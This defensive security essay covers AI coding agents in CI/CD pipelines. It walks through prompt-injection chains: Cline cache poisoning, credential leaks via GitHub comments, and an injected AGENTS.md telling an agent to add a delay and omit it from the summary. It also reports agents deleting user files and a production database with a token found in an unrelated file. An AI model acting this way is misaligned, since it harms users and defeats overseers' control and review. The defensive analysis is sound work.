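| Vendor response | No fix for over five weeks, then removal of the workflow and an incomplete change of credentials | Anthropic paid $100 and blocked one command; Google paid $1,337; GitHub closed the report, then reopened it and paid $500 | Anthropic issued several patches; Google changed its trust model for unattended runs; OpenAI separated the stages in its own workflow |

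Cline's maintainers had restricted the triage agent's token, and its workflow held none of the credentials for publishing releases. But GitHub Actions lets workflows cache downloaded packages for reuse, and Willison (2026) explains that Cline's triage workflow and nightly release workflow used the same cache entry. An attacker could persuade the agent to install a package whose code replaced the cached files. The release workflow would load those files that night with the publishing credentials available. These credentials could also publish Cline's normal releases, because the marketplaces didn't separate those releases from the nightly versions.

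Clinejection exposes a gap in any rule that counts properties per session. Meta's rule would have required supervision of the triage run, which had all three properties because it held a model API key. But the attack didn't need that key. If the maintainers had moved it out of reach, the triage run would have had untrusted input and the ability to change state, while the release run would have had credentials and the ability to publish. Each run would have passed the rule on its own, but the triage run could still have affected the release run through the cache.

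Khan tested the injection in a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted code in every attempt. He had reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and received no substantive reply until he published it. Cline then removed the workflow within a day and replaced its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool. On 17 February, someone used the still-valid token to publish an unauthorised version of the tool, which also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that this version was available for about eight hours.

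Of the three cases, only this one had a known attack that reached users. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious, and the rest of the package was unchanged. The harm was limited only because the attacker chose to add something fairly harmless.

The attacker probably obtained the token through the triage agent, though nobody has proved it. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February that matched traces of his own public cache-poisoning tool. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that someone found his test before he published it and used the same flaw. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen.

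Comment and Control was simpler, because the agents published the stolen credentials on GitHub itself. Anthropic's and Google's agents posted them in comments, and GitHub's Copilot agent put them in a pull request. Copilot had three extra protections. A filter hid credentials from the shell but did not cover every process on the machine. A scanner searched commits for secrets but did not recognise the credentials in the form the agent published. A firewall limited network destinations but had to allow GitHub because the agent's job was to push code there, and an egress allowlist (the list of destinations that a sandboxed program may contact) cannot block a destination that the task requires.

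Guan describes demonstrations and reports no thefts from real projects. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the repository, so an attack through a pull request title works only where the maintainers have changed that default. Issues are a more direct route, although a person first had to assign the issue to Copilot in attacks on that agent. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the vendors published an advisory. Projects that had locked their workflows to an older version might therefore never have learned of the problem.

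Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories with their default configurations, so the results are harder to blame on careless setup. Meged says that each of Anthropic's patches fixed the specific hole but also showed where to look next. In the last round, he recovered secrets without connecting to an attacker's server, performing a write or leaving a log entry, so monitoring that looks only for those signs would have missed the theft.

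According to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD*, one of Novee's attacks on Google's Gemini CLI used a crafted settings file that could run commands on the machine before the sandbox started. Google gave the problem the maximum severity score of 10.0. Better training against injection could not have prevented the attack, because the commands ran before the model had read anything.

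Novee sells penetration testing, so it benefits from alarming findings, but the vendors' patches and Google's severity score support its technical claims. According to PointGuard AI, nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Novee disclosed the flaws. All three cases come from researchers who were looking for weaknesses, so they show that these chains work in real products but not how often attackers use them.

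### How influence outlasts a run

A hijacked run can affect later runs, even though the runner and the job's token usually last only as long as the job. It can leave behind comments, branches, saved packages and files, which a later run may treat as trustworthy because they came from inside the project.

Instruction files are especially useful to an attacker. In Novee's attack on Codex, a workflow ran the agent in several stages that shared a folder. Text in the attacker's issue led one stage to write to AGENTS.md. The next stage loaded that file as project instructions, so the text no longer looked like part of a stranger's issue. OpenAI has since separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as an untrusted input, but Underhill reports that other projects with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

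An attacker can also plant such a file without sending the agent any text. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a compromised code library detected that it was running alongside Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file containing instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of the pull request summary. The attacker could already run code on that machine through the library, and the file extended that access to the code the agent proposed. A reviewer who relied on the summary would not have learned of the delay.

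Saved approvals can cause harm with no attacker involved. When a developer tells Claude Code to run a command and not ask again, the harness stores the whole command in a settings file, including any password it contains. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found public copies of this file in 103,617 repositories, and that the file exposed secrets in 1,994 of them, or about 2%. The developer had approved the command, the harness had saved it as designed, and someone later committed the file, in many cases with Claude as co-author. Claude Code tries to make Git ignore the file, but the ignore rule stays on the developer's machine.

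An attacker could use an agent's long-term memory in the same way. Some agents save notes for future sessions, and a hijacked agent could save the attacker's instruction as a lesson about the project. The harness would then load it into later prompts with no sign of its origin. None of the three pipeline cases used memory like this, so the evidence for this route is weaker than for caches and files.

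A message to a second agent has a similar effect. Suppose the triage agent posts a comment recommending a package, and the maintainers' coding agent acts on triage comments. The coding agent receives the advice from the project's own account, even though the recommendation came from a stranger's issue. Tenet's variant of the Sentry attack worked this way, with Sentry's own AI passing on the false fix.

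The maintainers should therefore count the three properties across all runs and agents that share data. Meged recommends tracing every path by which a later stage with different privileges uses an agent's output, or anything else the agent can influence. For the triage agent, that means following its comments, branches and cache entries to whatever reads them. Meged also argues that the later stage should recheck this material before using it, rather than rely on an earlier decision that it was safe.

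After an attack, the maintainers have to delete or restore everything the agent could have written, examine later runs that used it, revoke every credential that any of those runs could reach, and confirm that the old credentials no longer work. Stopping the agent does not remove a poisoned cache entry or an altered instruction file, and it does not cancel a stolen credential. Cline removed its triage workflow on 9 February, but the unauthorised release still came eight days later.

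## Credentials and the misuse of authority

Whoever published the unauthorised Cline release first had to obtain a token. An attacker who steers an agent can instead direct it to misuse the valid credentials it already holds. The harm depends largely on what those credentials allow.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler on a shared computer that had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder. The compiler used its own permission to write to the file and overwrote the billing records, which the customer had no right to change.

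The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the folder, but not on whose behalf it was writing. GitHub's check on the triage agent's token has the same gap, since it cannot determine on whose behalf the agent is pushing. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but do not, by default, check whether each call is authorised.

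The principle of least privilege predates Hardy's example. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) proposed that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Least privilege would not have stopped Hardy's customer from naming the billing file, but a compiler without write access to that file could not have overwritten it.

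An agent that runs under a developer's own login can open the developer's files and use any command-line tool that is already logged in to GitHub or a cloud provider. It has all the access the developer might need in a year, even if its task is only to correct a typo. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for role-based permissions because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task. They could rely on the person's judgement to leave most of that access unused. An agent may use any of it, and the platform's logs will record its actions under the developer's name.

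### Damage without an attacker

In July 2026, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files while running in Codex. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, said that in most of the cases his team investigated, Codex was running in full access mode, without the sandbox or Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model had tried to redefine HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

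A command that deletes files under HOME can remove scratch files or a person's documents, depending on the variable's value when the command runs. For example, if an agent sets HOME to a scratch folder in one shell session but runs the deletion in another, the command acts on the person's real home directory. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records a report by the investor Matt Shumer that a sub-agent got this value wrong during a cleanup task and deleted most of the files in his home directory.

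OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare and said they should not happen even in full access mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it. OpenAI also fixed a flaw that could turn on full access mode unintentionally, so some affected users may never have chosen it. Renascence's account is second-hand and attributes the deletions to a cleanup routine. Sottiaux's statement, which attributes them to a mistake by the model, is better evidence of the cause.

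Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that Codex's default mode asks for approval often, while full access removes both the interruptions and the oversight. Avoiding the interruptions gives developers a reason to choose full access, but that mode also lets the agent delete every file the developer can delete, most of which have nothing to do with the task.

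On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used a cloud credential to delete the production database and volume-level backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that this took a single API call to Railway, its cloud provider. According to an account posted on bubbles.town, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system that developers use for testing. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and found a token in an unrelated file. The token was created for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production volumes, without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups, because Railway kept them on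 the same volume.

Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. The restoration confirms that the deletion happened, but the agent's reasons are less certain. Crane's headline says the agent "confessed in writing", but a model's explanation of an earlier action is new text and may not describe what led to the action.

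An agent may be able to take actions it isn't authorised to take. The PocketOS agent's token worked in production, although nobody had asked the agent to touch production. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that some agents in a July 2026 evaluation took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

### A separate identity for the agent

The first remedy is to stop lending the agent a person's login. Microsoft (2026) recommends a managed identity, an account that the identity service issues and controls for the agent, with a role that grants only the access it needs. Microsoft's documentation for its office services describes three ways in which an agent can obtain access:

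| Pattern | How Microsoft describes the access | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a user | Temporary, set when the request is made | The agent can use rights of the user that the task does not need |
| As an application | Set by the permissions the application receives | A user can get something through the agent that they could not get alone |
| As a user in its own right | Persistent and accumulating | Access from old tasks stays available in new ones |

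A safer design limits the agent to actions that both it and the person who assigned the task are permitted to take. The agent has its own account with fixed permissions, and the login system attaches the person's verified identity to the agent's requests. The service that receives a request checks both sets of permissions before allowing the action.

Suppose a company's coding agent can read 40 private repositories and a contractor can read three, one of which is closed to the agent. A service that checks both accounts lets the contractor read only two through the agent. If it checked only the agent's account, the contractor could read all 40, and the agent would be a confused deputy. The requester's identity has to come from the login system, because a prompt can make the model supply any name. Logging both identities lets an investigator separate the agent's actions from the requester's.

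The triage agent shows a limit of this design. A stranger who opens an issue can comment on it but cannot add labels, so an agent limited by the stranger's permissions could not add labels either. The maintainers would probably name themselves as the requester, since they set up the workflow, and the intersection would then place no limit on the stranger. Combining identities stops people from using the agent to exceed their own access, but injected text can still use the access of the person who started the task, such as a maintainer, because the request does come from that person.

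An identity service can also bar agents from holding certain permissions. In Microsoft's service, even an administrator cannot grant an agent the permission that gives full control of all user accounts. This prevents a takeover of the whole organisation, but a user can still let the agent read their own mail and files, and one mailbox may hold everything an attacker wants.

### Tokens limited by resource, action and time

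A token should specify which resources it can reach, which actions it allows and when it expires. The PocketOS token was apparently meant only for managing domains, but Railway did not enforce that limit. Restricting the token to either domain changes or the staging system would have prevented the deletion. A short lifetime might also have helped if the token had expired before the agent found it, but it could not have stopped an agent that already had a valid token, because the deletion took only seconds. Expiry mostly protects against stolen or forgotten tokens.

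Researchers found a flaw in OpenAI's Codex in which commands hidden in the name of a branch (a separate line of changes in a repository) could expose GitHub tokens. SiliconANGLE reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had responded by improving the escaping of text that Codex passes to the shell and by limiting the tokens' scope and lifetime during tasks. Escaping works for shell commands but not for prompts. If another flaw gets past the escaping, the token limits restrict what an attacker can do with an exposed token and for how long.

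*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between approving each call and keeping an agent at least privilege over time. The first does not ensure the second. Suppose a maintainer reasonably lets an agent read a private repository for the third step of a task. If the permission lasts until the end of the session, text that the agent reads at step 40 can cause it to access the repository again. The permission should end with the step that needed it. In November 2025, Microsoft introduced time-bound access packages for agents, which remove access after a set period even if nobody remembers to revoke it. However, the time limit applies to an access assignment, and a step in an agent's task may last only a few seconds.

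### Keeping the credential out of the agent's reach

Even a narrow token is worth stealing if the agent can print it. A credential broker is a separate program that holds the token and adds it to requests on the agent's behalf. For a comment, this works as follows:

1. The agent sends the broker a request that contains the issue number and the text, but no token.
2. The broker checks that the request goes to GitHub and is of a permitted kind.
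3. The broker adds the token and sends the request.
4. GitHub replies to the broker, which passes the reply to the agent without the token.

The broker has to run where the agent's shell cannot read its memory or files. GitHub's agentic workflows do this with separate containers. The rest of the machine also needs checking for credentials. GitHub's standard step for copying a repository onto a runner has by default left the job's token available to later Git commands, so an agent's shell may be able to find it. Maintainers can switch this off.

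Having brokers hold all the triage agent's keys closes all nine paths by which an attacker could steal one. Removing the agent's shell also closed all nine, but brokers let the agent keep the shell, which it needs to reproduce faults.

The broker prevents theft of the token but not its misuse. A steered agent can still ask the broker to post a harmful comment, and if the request is of a permitted kind, the broker will attach a valid token and become the confused deputy. The broker is only as strict as the rules it applies to each call, and it offers no protection if the agent can reach other credentials, as at PocketOS, where the agent found its token in a file.

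### Protected branches and deployment approvals

Code hosts can also restrict the most damaging actions, whoever attempts them. On GitHub, maintainers can protect a branch, usually the main one from which they build releases. GitHub then accepts changes to it only through pull requests with the required approvals and passing tests. An agent hijacked by prompt injection can still use its write access to propose harmful code, but it cannot merge that code into the protected branch on its own.

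A separate identity also matters for branch protection. GitHub does not let users approve their own pull requests, but if one agent opens a pull request under its own account, another agent using a maintainer's login can approve it, and GitHub will count this as a human review. An agent with an administrator's login might also remove the branch rule. Protection covers only the branches that maintainers select, and a push to another branch can start a workflow that runs the new code.

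Deployment approvals protect a later stage by letting maintainers attach release credentials to a named environment, such as "production", and require a reviewer. GitHub then pauses any job that uses the environment and withholds the environment's secrets until the reviewer approves. This would have paused the nightly Cline release that loaded the poisoned cache. But a reviewer who looked only at the source code would have had no reason to refuse, because the attacker's code was in the cached packages.

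### Authorisation in MCP

An agent often reaches a platform through an MCP server, which adds another party that holds or receives tokens. MCP's authorisation rules for servers reached over the network build on OAuth, a standard for letting one service use an account on another. A scope is OAuth's term for a named permission.

The harness first contacts the MCP server without a token. The server rejects the request and identifies the authorisation server it trusts. The user logs in there and agrees to certain scopes, and the authorisation server issues a token for use with that MCP server only. The harness sends this token with each request. The MCP server has to check that the token is valid, that it was issued for this server, and that its scopes cover the action. MCP servers that run on the developer's machine usually take credentials from local settings instead, so this protection may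 not apply to them.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that MCP recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when a task needs them. A server also has to recognise that a broad scope can include a narrower one. If a token allows writing to issues and writing includes reading, the server should not request read permission separately. Requesting scopes gradually limits what the first token can do, but each request requires another decision from the user. Injected text can also prompt the agent to ask for more access, which the user sees as a request from a familiar tool during a task they started.

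If the MCP server needs to call GitHub, it must not forward the token it received from the harness, a practice known as token passthrough. It has to obtain its own GitHub token, whose permissions GitHub checks separately. Token passthrough is dangerous because a token that works at both the MCP server and GitHub lets a malicious or compromised server contact GitHub directly, with all the caller's rights and none of the server's own restrictions. If servers accept tokens issued for other services, a thief can also use a token stolen from one service at another. Finally, GitHub's logs attribute the server's actions to the original caller, which makes it hard to find out that the server was responsible.

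Using separate tokens does not limit the permissions of the server's own token. If a server uses one powerful GitHub token for all its users and checks only that a caller has logged in, any logged-in caller can use that token's permissions. The server has to check what each caller is allowed to do before carrying out a request.

### Rewriting the triage agent's token

The triage agent's original token could post comments and push code. To sort issues, the agent only has to read the code and write to issues, so the maintainers can put this in the workflow file:

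```
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: write
```

If a workflow lists any permissions, GitHub sets the unlisted ones to none, except for access to basic information about the repository. Without write access to the code, the agent can't push a fix, but it can still describe one. If the maintainers want fixes as pull requests, a separate job with write access can open them from the agent's staged changes. That job should copy the changes without running them, because a stranger may have influenced what the agent wrote.

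The reduced token still allows more than the task requires, because GitHub grants write access to issues for a whole repository. A run that started with issue 1347 can change any other issue in it. The maintainers can restrict access further by giving the agent only read access and having a separate step post one comment and add permitted labels to the issue that started the run. They can also place the model key behind a broker.

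| What an injected agent could do | Original token | Reduced token | Read-only token, staged writes and a broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push harmful code | Yes | No | No |
| Edit or close other issues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish the model key | Yes | Yes | No |
| Post false advice under the project's name | Yes | Yes | Yes, in one comment |
| Add a wrong label | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the permitted list |
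| Run up the model bill | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to any spending limit |
| Poison a shared package cache | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the maintainers separate the cache |

False advice is the hardest item to remove, because posting advice is the agent's job. The token's permissions do not control the cache, as the Cline case showed.

Some of the limits are finer than a GitHub token can express. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which least privilege should apply, and each has a counterpart in the triage workflow:

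| Level | What it limits | Example for the triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | No tool for pushing code |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | No comment until the agent has read the issue |
| Argument | The object or content of the call | Comments only on the issue that started the run |
| Data | How much a tool returns | Search results without email addresses |
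| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that searches the code cannot comment |

The token can enforce parts of the first level. The others need software that examines individual calls or filters their results.

### Knowing what a task needs

Setting any of these limits requires knowing in advance what the task needs. This is fairly easy for the triage agent, because it does the same job every day. A general coding agent may receive a task like "find out why the release failed", which could require access to build logs, another repository or a cloud account, depending on what the agent finds. If its permissions are too narrow, it stops or asks for more, but if they are too broad, an attacker can use the excess access by injecting instructions.

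Letting an agent choose which tool to use is risky. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than the task needed over 30% of the time, even though a less powerful tool would have worked. Real tasks may be less clear-cut than those in such tests. ToolPrivBench, a benchmark for this behaviour, excludes scenarios in which human reviewers found the difference in privilege ambiguous.

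Models also make mistakes when they write permission lists. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which leading models left out permissions that the task needed and granted unused or sensitive ones. Telling a model to be stricter would not be enough, because it might remove a necessary permission and keep a dangerous one.

MiniScope, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, makes the choice by calculation. It derives the relationships between permissions from OAuth scopes, so nobody has to write the policy by hand, and then looks for the set with the lowest cost that covers the required calls. In its simplest form, this kind of problem gives each permission *s* a cost *c*ₛ and a variable *x*ₛ, which is 1 if the agent receives the permission and 0 if it does not. The software minimises the total cost

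∑ *c*ₛ*x*ₛ

on the condition that every planned call has at least one permission that allows it.

Suppose an agent has to read an issue and comment on a pull request. Write access to issues allows both calls and has a weight of 3. Read access to issues, with a weight of 1, and write access to pull requests, with a weight of 4, also allow both calls when combined, for a total of 5. The calculation selects write access to issues because its weight is lower. If the maintainers consider pull requests less sensitive and lower that weight to 2, both options total 3, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. Neither set of permissions contains the other, and removing anything from either would stop the agent from doing the task, so both are minimal and the task has no single least privilege. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that MiniScope's description does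 not discuss whether its best answer is unique. The result also depends on weights that somebody has to set and on a list of calls that may be wrong.

*PAuth*, from researchers at Microsoft, ties permissions to the user's task. OAuth typically grants permission for a kind of operation, such as making payments, while a task-limited permission would cover paying one particular bill. *PAuth* derives these limits from the user's request in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also warns that a manipulated prompt could ask for broader access than the user intended.

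*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a harness for coding agents that predicts what authority a task needs before the agent reads any repository text or tool output. Ordinary software checks the prediction and turns it into a limit for the whole task, including any authority passed to sub-agents. Because the limit is already set, an instruction hidden in a README cannot raise it, although it can still lead the agent to misuse the authority within it. The drawback is that CapScope must make this prediction without seeing the files that would show what the task involves.

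In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan combines three sources of limits: a maximum for the agent's role, a classifier that reads the task, and a list of permissions that the agent may never hold together. The list could, for example, stop the classifier from granting both access to secrets and the ability to post publicly in the same run. Noyan argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential that is absent from its context, however capable the agent is. This is true only if the credential is also absent from everywhere else the agent can look, since the PocketOS agent got the token for production without anyone granting it.

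There is no agreed way to compare these systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes measuring the share of attacks prevented, false denials, delay and the burden on users. False denials affect security as well as convenience, because developers who encounter too many can easily switch to full access mode.

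## Limiting files, network and processes with a sandbox

In most of the July deletions that OpenAI investigated, Codex was running in full access mode, without its sandbox. With the default sandbox on, a command started in a project folder could not have deleted the developer's home folder, whatever value HOME held. A sandbox limits the files, network destinations and processes that a command can reach, and the same limits apply whether the command came from a mistake, an injected instruction or a legitimate request. Willison (2026) points out in *External sandboxes for coding agents* that this protection does not depend on any model's judgement. He considers it most important for cheap models and local models, which make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection.

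### One command from start to finish

Suppose the triage agent wants to reproduce a fault and calls its shell tool to run `npm test`, the usual command for testing a JavaScript project. The tests are code from the repository and from the packages it installs, so the maintainers cannot know everything the command will do. In a typical sandbox, it runs like this:

1. The harness asks the operating system to start the command with reduced permissions.
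2. The command starts other programs, and each one inherits the same limits.
3. When a program opens a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks the path and the type of access against the sandbox's rules. A test can read the source code and write a log in the project folder. If it tries to change a settings file in the home folder, it gets an error.
4. When a program opens a connection, it can reach only a proxy, a separate program that relays traffic. The proxy looks up the destination in its list and either connects or refuses.
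5. The command ends, and the harness adds its output, including any errors, to the model's context.

When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may try another approach, or the harness may ask for approval to run it outside the sandbox.

Step 4 works only if programs cannot bypass the proxy. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI ran into this problem. macOS and Linux have suitable tools for confining a command, but Windows had none, so Codex users on Windows had to approve nearly every command or choose full access.

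OpenAI's first Windows prototype created a new identity for the sandbox. Windows allowed a write only if both the developer's account and this identity had permission, so OpenAI could give the identity access to the project folder and little else. This worked well for files. To block network access, the prototype pointed the proxy settings to an address where nothing answered. Git and package installers usually follow these settings, so their connections failed as intended. But any program could ignore the settings and open its own connection, and Wiesen calls this protection "advisory".

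Windows Firewall could enforce the limit, but not on the sandboxed commands alone while they ran under the developer's own account. Codex now runs them under one of two accounts it creates, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline account. The setup is more complicated as a result and requires administrator rights.

### Operating-system sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

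Codex restricts programs on the developer's existing system. A container gives a program its own files but shares the host's kernel, while a virtual machine runs a complete guest operating system with its own kernel, as Akamai's *什么是沙盒技术？* ("What is sandboxing?") explains.

| | Operating-system sandbox | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the host | The kernel, installed tools and any files the rules allow | The kernel and any folders the user connects | The hardware and any folders the user connects |
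| What an escape requires | A gap in the rules or a flaw in the kernel | A mistake in the settings or a flaw in the kernel | A mistake in the settings or a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine |
| Start-up cost | Lowest, because it starts an ordinary program | Low once someone has prepared the container's files | Usually highest, because a second operating system has to start |
| Fit with existing tools | Best, because commands use the tools already installed | Someone has to install the tools again | Someone has to install the tools again, and some may need the host's system |

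A virtual machine generally isolates best because the programs inside never use the host's kernel directly. However, *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) cites cases in which agents escaped from virtual machines, as well as from containers, by exploiting misconfigurations and software bugs.

OpenAI chose an operating-system sandbox for Codex mainly because of the last row. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published on 18 November 2026, explains that many developers' laptops have custom setups that take work to reproduce in a container, and that some tasks depend on tools that run on the host. Wiesen rejected two of Windows's built-in options for similar reasons. AppContainer suits apps whose needs are known in advance, but Codex may run almost any developer tool. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have kept Codex away from the developer's actual files and tools,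 and it isn't available on Windows Home.

These reasons are much weaker for agents that run on a server. A service that runs agents for many customers has no personal laptop setup to preserve, and an agent that escapes its sandbox could expose one customer's data to another. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, which advises developers who build their own agents, recommends isolated computing environments such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users who must not share data.

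The triage agent's hosted runner is a virtual machine that separates the job from GitHub's other customers. The repository token and the model key are in the same virtual machine as the agent. To keep the agent from accessing them, the maintainers need another boundary within the machine, such as the containers in GitHub's agentic workflows.

In Willison's prototypes, a coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) runs on the developer's Mac but sends its commands to a separate Linux sandbox. The sandbox can access only the folders the developer has chosen and has no network access by default. Willison considered putting the agent inside the sandbox too, but kept it outside so that it could not modify itself or its immediate environment, and because this makes the boundary easier to audit. Because the commands run on Linux, tests that need macOS software will not work.

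### Why Codex allows what it does

Codex users set the sandbox's limits through a permission profile, which OpenAI's *Permissions* defines as a named policy combining file rules with network rules. The built-in workspace profile makes three choices for a session in a Git repository:

| Default | OpenAI's reason | Remaining risk or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commands can write in the workspace, except in folders such as `.git` and `.codex` | The agent can edit source code without asking each time | Harmful changes to files that other programs will run later |
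| Commands can read most of what the user can read | Compilers and build tools need files from outside the repository | Commands may be able to read API keys stored elsewhere on the machine |
| Commands have no network access | They cannot upload what they read | The agent needs extra access to download packages |

The protected folders show that how a file is later used matters more than where it is written. The `.git` folder can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, for example when a developer makes a commit. If a sandboxed command could change a hook, the altered script could later run with the developer's full permissions. The `.codex` folder holds Codex's settings, which a command could loosen for a later session if the folder were not protected.

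OpenAI admits that installed packages leave a similar gap. Many JavaScript projects keep a copy of Prettier, a program that formats code, in a folder called `node_modules` inside the workspace. An agent could add malicious code to that copy. Git often ignores the folder, so the change might not appear in its list of modified files. If the developer's editor runs Prettier on every save, the next save would run the malicious code outside the sandbox.

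OpenAI responds by combining the sandbox with training that helps the model use its access as the user intended. Training does not help when a program the agent runs makes the change. For example, a malicious package could alter Prettier during `npm test` without the model choosing to do so. A developer could reduce the risk by making installed packages read-only for tasks that do not need to change them, or by reinstalling them before using them outside the sandbox. On a hosted runner, the altered package is deleted with the machine unless the workflow saves it somewhere, such as the shared cache in the Cline attack.

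The safety of the default read access depends heavily on the network setting. A command that reads an API key cannot upload it while the network is off, but a developer who turns on unrestricted network access to download packages removes that protection. Codex can instead limit which destinations commands can reach, and according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, these limits also apply to any programs that a command starts.

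The Codex sandbox covers only the shell, so even with the network off, an agent can still leak a key in a comment it posts through an MCP server.

### Egress allowlists

GitLab, another code host, lets users run agents as "flows" on CI/CD runners. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes how the company confines these flows with Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, a program that checks every network request and limits access to files. A flow can write to its working folder and a temporary folder, but cannot read the folder where SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines) are usually stored.

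The sandbox limits network access with an egress allowlist. By default, the list contains the machine itself, the host that runs the container, the customer's GitLab site and the GitLab service that manages the flow. Downloads from the npm registry would therefore fail until someone adds the registry to the list.

Administrators decide whether projects can allow additional domains. In flexible mode, GitLab adds a project's allowed domains to the administrator's list. In strict mode, it ignores them, although the project can still block more domains. GitLab reads the project's settings only from the default branch, so an agent that edits them on another branch gains no access unless someone merges the change.

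A longer allowlist saves work but gives an attacker more ways to take data out. GitLab offers a ready-made list of more than 100 domains for package registries and development tools, and warns that someone could use them for this. The list includes GitHub's site for sharing snippets of text and a wildcard for Amazon's S3 storage service. Anyone can open an account with either service, and a rule that allows all of S3 does not distinguish the project's storage from an attacker's.

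GitLab also points out that each allowed service extends what an agent can reach, because an agent that takes over the service can use its connections. For example, if the triage agent could run commands on an internal build server, it could reach any site the server could reach. Maintainers should therefore check what the agent could do through each allowed service, and prefer a narrow internal package mirror to a general hosting service where they can.

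### When the sandbox cannot start

GitLab's sandbox works only if its runtime software is installed and the job has permission to create certain kinds of isolation on the runner. If either is missing, the flow by default runs without the sandbox (known as "failing open") and writes a warning to the job log. The allowlist then has no effect, and the flow can contact any destination the runner can reach. Because the job still finishes normally, maintainers may not notice the warning until much later, if at all.

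A system that fails closed stops instead. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail when the sandbox is unavailable, and individual projects cannot turn it off. The maintainers should choose to fail closed for the triage agent. An issue would then stay unsorted until someone repairs the runner, but that is usually a smaller problem than failing open, which would let a stranger's issue reach an agent with no network limits.

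The new setting only checks that the job has a command with the expected name, so it is not a complete guarantee. A project that uses its own container image or setup script controls what that command does. GitLab also warns that setup scripts run before the sandbox starts and can read every variable in the flow's environment, including the access tokens of the user who triggered the flow. Anyone who can change the script can therefore affect what runs with another user's credentials. GitLab recommends requiring a security reviewer's approval for such changes.

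Administrators can add a limit that does not depend on the job, such as a firewall on the runner's host. If a custom image lacks the sandbox software, the firewall still blocks forbidden destinations. It covers only the network, so it does not replace the missing file limits.

### Permitted calls with valid credentials

The triage agent's allowlist must include GitHub's API. Because the sandbox checks only where a connection goes, it also lets through comments that contain a stolen key.

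A proxy that can read requests might allow those that fetch data and block those that change it, or it might act as a credential broker. Willison's proxy and the one in Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) both do the latter. Even a broker passes on any harmful request that its rules permit.

A sandbox could have prevented the PocketOS deletion by blocking the agent from contacting Railway or from reading the file that held the token. But if the task had required access to both, an ordinary sandbox would have allowed the deletion, and only a control on the action itself, such as a narrower token, could have stopped it.

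akingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, makes a similar distinction in a survey of products that include Docker Sandbox and Microsoft Execution Containers. It treats control over an agent's actions as a separate layer from the file and network boundaries. GitLab likewise uses a composite identity to limit a flow's access to GitLab itself, which the sandbox always allows the flow to contact.

### Keeping the limits after an escape

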